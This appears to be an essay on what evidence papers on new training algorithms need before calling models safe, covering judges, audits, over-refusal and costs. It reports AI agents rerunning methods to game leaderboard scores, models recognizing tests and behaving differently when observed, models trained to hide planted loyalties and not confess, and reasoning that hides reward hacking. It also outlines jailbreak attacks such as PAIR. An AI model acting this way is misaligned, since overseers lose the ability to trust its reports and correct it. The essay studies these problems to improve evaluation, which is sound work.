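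In 26 of the 39 cases, the agent had only rerun the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In one case, the agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the cheating attempts became a method that the paper reports. Human researchers can do the same by training with several random seeds and publishing the best run. A reader who sees only the final paper can't detect this, whereas Chen and colleagues had a record of every attempt.

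### Tests that a model can recognize

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using Petri audits as the score. The trained model scored 65%, close to the 72% of the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. Either score could partly reflect the model recognizing the audit, so the similar scores don't establish that the two models have similar values.

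The arithmetic for clean tests gets much worse if this happens. Suppose a model recognizes a share r of its tests and never misbehaves in those. Only the remaining tests provide any information about how it behaves when it believes nobody is testing it, so the limit becomes

highest failure rate not ruled out ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − r))

If the model recognizes 90% of tests, 1,000 clean tries count as only 100, which can't rule out a failure rate of 3%. If it recognizes all of them, no number of tries is enough. Researchers rarely know what fraction of tests a model recognizes. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that increased signs in the transcripts that the model recognized a test. This is a sensible precaution, but a model might recognize a test without writing anything about it.

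Excerpts that OpenAI published from models' written reasoning show models considering whether someone is checking their work. In one, a model working on an impossible coding task considered whether "hidden tests" would run after it submitted its answer. In another, a model was told not to use code for intermediate calculations. It considered doing so anyway, reasoned that whoever inspected the conversation would see the code, and decided to comply. In the second case, the prospect of being observed appears to have influenced what the model did. A few chosen excerpts can't show how common this is, but a claim about a model's disposition has to cover situations where the model doesn't expect to be observed.

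### Looking for behaviours that someone planted

Running an audit on models with known problems can show how much it misses. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden behaviours. The 14 behaviours included secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. The researchers planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents that described the model as behaving that way. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods.

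The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model at length, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding summaries of Petri audits lowered this to 30.9%, and the best of the 13 tool setups, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised it to 58.0%. With that tool, the auditor succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, but most of the tool's advantage disappeared on models trained on example conversations and with the stronger method of training them not to confess.

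These rates can be used to estimate how much a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. Suppose that chance is 10% for a new model, with behaviours like these. If an auditor would find the behaviour 35.5% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean audit lowers the chance to 6.7%, or to 4.5% with the best tool. The reduction would be smaller if the auditor sometimes reported hidden behaviours in models that had none. This experiment couldn't measure how often that happens, because every model had a planted behaviour and the auditor always had to guess.

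Adding a second kind of audit is often more useful than repeating the first, because different audits miss different behaviours. The basic auditor found a behaviour related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. With the Petri summaries, those figures were 37 and 41.

AuditBench may make auditing look harder or easier than it would be in practice. Its auditor, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a stronger one might do better. The Petri audits used general scenarios that mostly offered chances for serious sabotage, while Chen and colleagues wrote instructions for each failure they were studying, so 30.9% isn't an estimate of how often Chen and colleagues' audits would succeed. But AuditBench used fairly simple methods to hide the behaviours, which may have made them easier to find. A method paper typically does no such audit, so its clean results provide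 even less evidence about disposition.

### When bad behaviour disappears from the reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of bad intentions. This can reveal problems that don't show in the answer, but only if training hasn't changed what the model writes.

To estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed a small training run that it had already done. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They concern reward hacking, where a model gets credit for a task without really doing it. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of it in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from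 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions track the true number of shortcuts, the model took 26% more shortcuts at the end than at the start, and the number it took silently rose from about 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts at the start. Someone who measured only what the model wrote would have seen a large improvement even though the behaviour was getting worse.

In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests direct pressure on the reasoning made the model mention them less. The run was small and wasn't part of training any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to larger runs.

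A different kind of training pressure can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that open models learned to take shortcuts during reinforcement learning. When training included RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the models still took shortcuts but wrote in their reasoning that they were solving the task properly. The models also behaved very badly on some misalignment tests but not on others, so a paper that used only the latter tests could have reported a clean result.

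## What a minimal safety evaluation would contain

Few research groups could run every check described so far on one algorithm. Most papers don't need them all, because the evidence a paper needs depends on its claims. Several researchers have proposed standards for safety evaluations. None of these standards is specifically for papers on new training algorithms, but together they contain most of what a standard for such papers would need.

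### The existing proposals

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) makes the recommendations that most closely fit method papers. It calls for larger test sets and for researchers to use each set in full. Testing on a subset of 50 prompts saves money, but everyone who later wants a fair comparison has to rerun the older methods on the same 50. It also calls for every paper on a defence to report over-refusal alongside safety. Many such papers test general ability instead, although over-refusal takes little compute to measure because each prompt needs only one response. For judging, it recommends several judge models, a human check of about 100 outputs from each new method, and responses sampled with some randomness, as in a real chatbot.

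*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* gives people who build test sets ten recommendations, broken down into a 37-item checklist that marks how much effort each item takes. It rates reporting a confidence interval and stating whose values define harm as low effort, and tracking how often real users make each kind of request as high effort.

Yu and colleagues applied the checklist to AIR 2024, the source of their refusal figures for Claude 3 Haiku. The benchmark's designers took their categories of harm from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, and they compared their LLM judge with human labels. The benchmark still fully met only seven of the 37 items, partly met 15, and missed 15, including the one on confidence intervals. If a dedicated safety benchmark does this badly, it would be unreasonable to demand all 37 items from a paper whose main subject is an algorithm.

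*A Coin Flip for Safety* offers two datasets. ReliableBench contains the 41 HarmBench requests on which judges were most accurate. JudgeStressTest, meant for testing new judges, contains 971 responses that at most one of the four judges labelled correctly. Responses that are hard for some judges seem to be hard for others too. One judge's accuracy, for example, fell from 54% overall to 17% on responses that all the other judges got wrong.

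Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, which include transparency, full reporting of failures, independent verification, red-teaming and a written record of uncertainties. The obligations grow with the stakes:

- Exploratory work has to label its conjectures, list its uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest.
- Empirical claims that steer research need an analysis plan, full reporting of null results and a package that lets others repeat the work.
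- A claim that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures also needs a red-team report, and either an independent replication or an attempt by others to break the result.
- The full code applies to claims that people use to justify deployment.

Navaie describes the code as an unvalidated proposal. The planned validation ends with a trial in which a conference, funder or laboratory adopts the code for some papers and compares them with others.

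A fifth proposal comes from *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a study of papers on AI systems that improve themselves. It distinguishes five claims such a paper might make, for example that the final system is better or that the improvement process works repeatedly, and lists the experiment each claim needs. A paper that claims only a better final system doesn't have to show anything about the process. The same approach suits safety claims, which also differ in kind.

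### Where the proposals conflict

Beyer and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and Navaie all want uncertainty estimates and enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. They disagree with each other and with the judge audit mostly about which prompts to use, who should judge the responses, and what counts as harm.

ReliableBench goes against the advice to use test sets in full. Its 41 requests come from a random 100 of HarmBench's 400. A model that gave no harmful response to any of the 41 could still have a true failure rate of 7% on such requests. More seriously, ReliableBench leaves out requests that judges handle badly, and these may involve harms that are hard to recognize, such as subtle propaganda. A method paper that dropped them would test mainly for obvious harms. The full set is better if people can read some of the responses that are hard to judge, and ReliableBench is useful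 as an additional result if they can't.

The audit also weakens the case for using several judges, because its judges tended to make the same mistakes. Two judges can therefore agree and both be wrong, though disagreement between them is still a useful warning. A minimum standard should require human labels and leave the second judge optional.

Beyer and colleagues argue that no universal definition of harm exists, so tests of resistance to attack should use content that nearly all developers want their models to refuse. Yu and colleagues want authors to say whose values they used and to involve the people whom the harm affects. The first approach seems good enough for comparing two algorithms, because a dispute about what counts as harm would only make the result harder to interpret. It would be a poor basis for a claim about safety in ordinary use, since developers disagree about some of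 the harms that users experience.

Navaie scales the evidence to the stakes, while Chen, Zhu and Zheng match it to the claim. These approaches are compatible because the claim can determine what kinds of evidence a paper needs, and the stakes can determine how much. For example, a claim that a model produces fewer insults and a claim that it gives less help with biological weapons would need the same kinds of test, but the second would need far more prompts and outside checking.

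### A minimum for each kind of claim

The table below combines these proposals with the experiments described in earlier sections. None of the proposals contains it in this form, and nobody has tested it as a standard.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Can a method paper supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-fit | Named preference data, judge and baseline; equal tuning effort for both algorithms; an interval that covers variation between training runs; no use of "safe" or "harmless" for the result | Yes |
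| Test-set harm | A written definition of harm; separate scores for harm and helpfulness; an over-refusal test with closely matched safe prompts; the same starting model and data for both algorithms; equal tuning effort; several training runs of each; final test prompts that played no part in tuning; intervals; human labels for some responses that the judge flagged and some that it passed | Yes, at moderate cost |
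| Attack-resistance | Everything for test-set harm, plus known attacks and at least one attack designed against the new method; the number of tries per request; results for the strongest attack as well as the average; human reading of apparent successes | Partly, and better with outside attackers |
| Ordinary-use | Everything for test-set harm, plus realistic conversations; weights for how common and how severe each harm is; tests of the whole product; a comparison of what happens to real users | Only a rough estimate |
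| Disposition | Audits by people who didn't train the model; a measured rate at which those audits find planted behaviours; evidence about whether the model recognizes tests; written reasoning that training hasn't pushed to look good; monitoring after deployment | No, though it can report the result of an audit |

The first row requires little beyond what good method papers already do. It would mainly change their wording. The abstract of Rafailov and colleagues' DPO paper would pass because it mentions response quality and not safety. SimPER would have to either remove its conclusion about "safe and harmless" responses or meet the second row.

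Two requirements in the second row go beyond most of the proposals. One is human labels for responses that the judge passed. Without them, a new algorithm can look safer because its harmful responses are harder for the judge to spot. The other is a final test that played no part in tuning. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found such a test in only 60% of the 90 papers in which researchers described their own systems as self-improving. That figure is probably too high, because the share was 45% in the part of the sample that people coded independently.

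Most researchers who write method papers don't have the data to support an ordinary-use claim. They can estimate how often users would receive harmful answers by weighting test results with public chat logs, as Yu and colleagues did with WildChat. Yu and colleagues also suggest allowing a safety margin when going from test results to deployment, but they don't say how large it should be. To show that people come to less harm, a company would have to give the old and new models to comparable groups of users and track what happened. That would still miss some harms, because a company rarely learns whether a user acted on bad medical advice.

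No current test can establish that a model has safer aims. The best auditing setup in AuditBench missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs, and nobody knows how often it would miss behaviours that arise by accident. A method paper can still report that an audit found fewer signs of deception, provided it names the audit and doesn't present the result as a finding about the model's values.

### The minimum applied to QuietPO

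The invented QuietPO paper rests on one training run of each algorithm, 500 requests and an unchecked judge. Its abstract might read:

> QuietPO is a new preference optimization algorithm that makes language models substantially safer while preserving their helpfulness.

To make a test-set harm claim, the team first defines harm as text that would give someone practical help with fraud, illegal drugs or violence. It then collects 300 requests for each of these three categories, or 900 in total. With 900 requests, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a true fall in the rate of harmful responses from 12% to 8%, compared with about 56% for 500 requests. The team also prepares a harmless version of each request that keeps most of the wording.

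The team trains both algorithms from the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same preference pairs. It tries eight settings for each algorithm on a separate set of 400 prompts, then trains five final models per algorithm. Each final model answers the 900 harmful requests, the 900 harmless versions and AlpacaEval 2's 805 ordinary instructions. Two people then read a sample of 1,000 responses from each algorithm to the harmful requests, without knowing which algorithm produced each response.

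The costs below assume $3 per GPU-hour, ten GPU-hours per training run, one cent to generate and judge a response, and $25 an hour for readers. They exclude the researchers' time.

| Work | Quantity | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 16 training runs | $480 |
| Final training | 10 training runs | $300 |
| Responses and automated judging | 32,450 responses | $325 |
| Checking the harmless prompts | 900 prompts, one minute each | $375 |
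| Human labels | 2,000 responses, two readers, two minutes each | $3,300 |
| Total | | About $4,800 |

Most of the money goes to paying people to read responses, so cheaper computing wouldn't lower the total much. Each algorithm's sample contains 200 responses that the judge flagged and 800 that it passed. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | DPO | QuietPO |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests where the judge flagged the response | 12% | 8% |
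| Flagged responses that readers found harmful | 150 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| Passed responses that readers found harmful | 8 of 800 | 12 of 800 |
| Estimated rate of harmful responses | 9.9% | 7.0% |
| Harmless versions refused | 10% | 14% |

The estimate for DPO is 12% × 75% + 88% × 1%, or 9.9%. The same calculation for QuietPO gives 7.0%. The fall is therefore 2.9 points instead of the judge's four, because QuietPO's harmful responses got past the judge slightly more often. With plausible variation between requests, training runs and readers' samples, the 95% interval might run from 0.5 to 5.3 points. Suppose also that QuietPO wins 49% of comparisons with DPO on the ordinary instructions, with an interval from 46% to 52%. An abstract that matches these results would be longer and less exciting:

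> QuietPO is a variant of DPO. On 900 English requests for practical help with fraud, illegal drugs or violence, an estimated 7.0% of responses from QuietPO models were harmful, compared with 9.9% for DPO models trained on the same data (difference 2.9 points, 95% interval 0.5 to 5.3, five training runs each). QuietPO models also refused harmless versions of these requests more often (14% compared with 10%). Helpfulness on ordinary instructions did not clearly differ. The tests did not include attacks.

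Many readers would still find this result useful, though some of the improvement may come from extra caution. To find out how much, the team could rerun the five DPO models with a cautious system prompt, which would add 9,000 responses and another 1,000 for people to read.

Supporting a claim that a model resists attacks would cost several times as much. The team might run two standard attacks on 200 of the harmful requests. In the first, PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. According to Beyer and colleagues, PAIR needs up to 60 rounds per request, each with one response from the attacker, the target and the judge. Ten models would require up to 120,000 rounds, or $2,400 at two cents a round. The second attack, a search for token sequences that make the model comply, could take a GPU-hour per request, which would add $6,000.

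Both attacks are already public, so the team also needs one designed for QuietPO. For example, if QuietPO mainly makes models more likely to open with an apology, an attacker would look for prompts that force a different opening. Two researchers at $75 an hour would cost $12,000 for two weeks of this work. Reading each of about 600 apparent successes twice would cost another $1,000. The addition comes to roughly $21,000. Unless the team hired someone else, the attackers would still be the method's inventors.

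### What conferences required in 2026

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has no rule of this kind. NeurIPS (2026) requires every main-track paper to include a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, ethics and social impact, and rejects papers without one before review. Under its guidelines, claims should match the paper's results and reflect how far those results are likely to generalize. The checklist and appendices don't count toward the nine-page limit, so authors have room for the details of a safety test.

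The NeurIPS ethics code has an entry on safety, but it covers whether research could hurt people, not what evidence a paper needs to call a model safe. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers to check whether experiments or theory support a paper's claims and whether the authors are honest about weaknesses, but it sets no specific requirements for safety claims. A reviewer could still use these general rules to object to QuietPO's first abstract, since one judge's verdicts on 500 requests for help with crimes don't support the claim "substantially safer".

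Computational linguistics conferences have a similar checklist. It covers data collection, model training and evaluation, the amount of computation used, and the work's possible effects. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), conferences from EMNLP 2025 onward publish the completed checklist with each accepted paper. Misleading answers can lead to rejection without review. Readers who doubt a published safety claim can compare it with what the authors said about their test.

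### Cost to small groups

On the same assumptions, QuietPO's original experiment would have cost about $70, so the minimum evaluation for a test-set harm claim costs nearly 70 times as much. A company could easily pay the difference, but a student might not be able to. Yu and colleagues admit that their recommendations could widen inequalities between research groups.

The standard shouldn't stop anyone from publishing a small experiment. A student who can't afford to hire readers can report that a named judge flagged 8% of one model's responses to 500 requests and 12% of the other's. That statement is true and needs no further evidence. The paper needs the additional evidence only if its abstract says that the algorithm reduces harm.

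Small tests can also settle some questions. Beyer and colleagues point out that Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion needed only 50 requests to show in 2024 that adapted attacks nearly always succeed. A student could therefore refute a claim of attack resistance with a test that small, although a failed attack on 50 requests would do little to confirm one.

Some researchers object to the statistics as well as the cost. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, criticizes the NeurIPS checklist for adding statistical questions since 2021, when it had a single line about error bars. Recht thinks that line was reasonable, because it helps to know whether a result is stable when someone repeats the experiment, but sees the later additions as a burden on a field that has done well without them. This criticism is fair for very large effects, such as Safe RLHF's reduction of harm from 53% to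 2%, which is clear without a confidence interval. But the gap between QuietPO and DPO is small enough that the interval matters, and many method papers report gaps of about that size.

Beyer and colleagues raise a related objection, that machine learning has advanced quickly despite flawed measurements. Image generators, for instance, improved greatly while researchers criticized the standard score for disagreeing with human perception. But anyone can see when a generated image is bad. A rare harmful response may stay unnoticed until it hurts someone, so progress on safety probably depends more on the quality of the tests.

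### Publishing attacks

An attack designed to break QuietPO might also work on other models, so publishing it could help criminals. Navaie would let researchers choose between four levels of disclosure: publishing everything, removing the dangerous details, sharing those details only with vetted outsiders, or delaying release. Navaie compares this to the way drug companies publish trial results without publishing how to make the drug.

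A method paper would usually need to publish only the attacker's goals and knowledge of the model, the number of tries and the success rate, and share the prompts on request. Readers would have to trust the authors more, which is a real drawback. To keep authors from hiding weak results by claiming they are too dangerous to publish, Navaie wants a named committee, with at least one member from outside the project, to approve each restriction, and a public record of what the authors withheld. That seems excessive for an attack on a small research model if the same attack fails on deployed ones. If the attack works on a deployed model, NeurIPS already expects authors to follow the owner's procedure for reporting security flaws.

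### Box-ticking

Authors who have to meet a standard may look for the easiest way to satisfy its wording. In a survey by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 23 of the 26 papers that claimed a better improvement procedure included some comparison related to the claim. Only four made the comparison that tests it, between an earlier and a later procedure with the same starting point and the same budget. A rule that asked for "an adaptive attack" could similarly lead many papers to include a weak attack and few to include a serious one.

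More exact wording would help. A statement such as "Two people who had read the method spent 80 hours each trying to break it, and here are their best results" is harder to fake than a tick next to "adaptive test". Software can check whether a paper contains such a statement. For example, *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah et al., 2024) reports an experiment at NeurIPS 2024 in which a language model compared 234 volunteered papers with the conference's checklist. But a program that reads only the paper can't verify how hard anyone tried to break the method.

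Navaie proposes that conferences audit a random sample of the files that authors promised to release, and that a lottery select some high-stakes claims for independent testing. Authors would also keep a public list of known errors. Navaie concedes that a rich organization could still produce a convincing but empty record.

Another problem is that QuietPO's team may struggle to publish its result if it runs the full test and finds no reduction in harm. NeurIPS accepts negative results but tells reviewers that they must be surprising, and it isn't surprising for a new algorithm to be no safer than DPO. The team could still publish a preference-fit claim and report the harm results in the same paper, if reviewers don't penalize it for including them.

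### Who should do the work

Authors can compare harm most easily, because they already have models trained with both algorithms, but they are less suited to attacking their own method, since they gain little if the attack succeeds. Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for teams that propose credible ways to refute prominent claims. This would also spread the cost of the checks, so that a careful laboratory doesn't fall behind competitors that skip them.

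Researchers who do this work need somewhere to publish it, and NeurIPS (2026), in the track formerly called Datasets and Benchmarks, now invites papers that reproduce, audit or stress-test earlier evaluations. For such a paper, a student could take five published algorithms that their inventors call safe, train a model with each on the same data, and attack each model.

Reviewers can't be expected to repeat these experiments, but they can compare the abstract with the table of claims and ask for either the missing evidence or a weaker claim. Rewriting an abstract takes minutes. Deployers still have to test their own products, as defenders of win rates argue, and only deployers can gather most of the evidence for an ordinary-use claim. If they published even the direction of their results for each algorithm they tried, the inventors would learn whether a lower harm rate on a few hundred prompts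 had made any difference to users.
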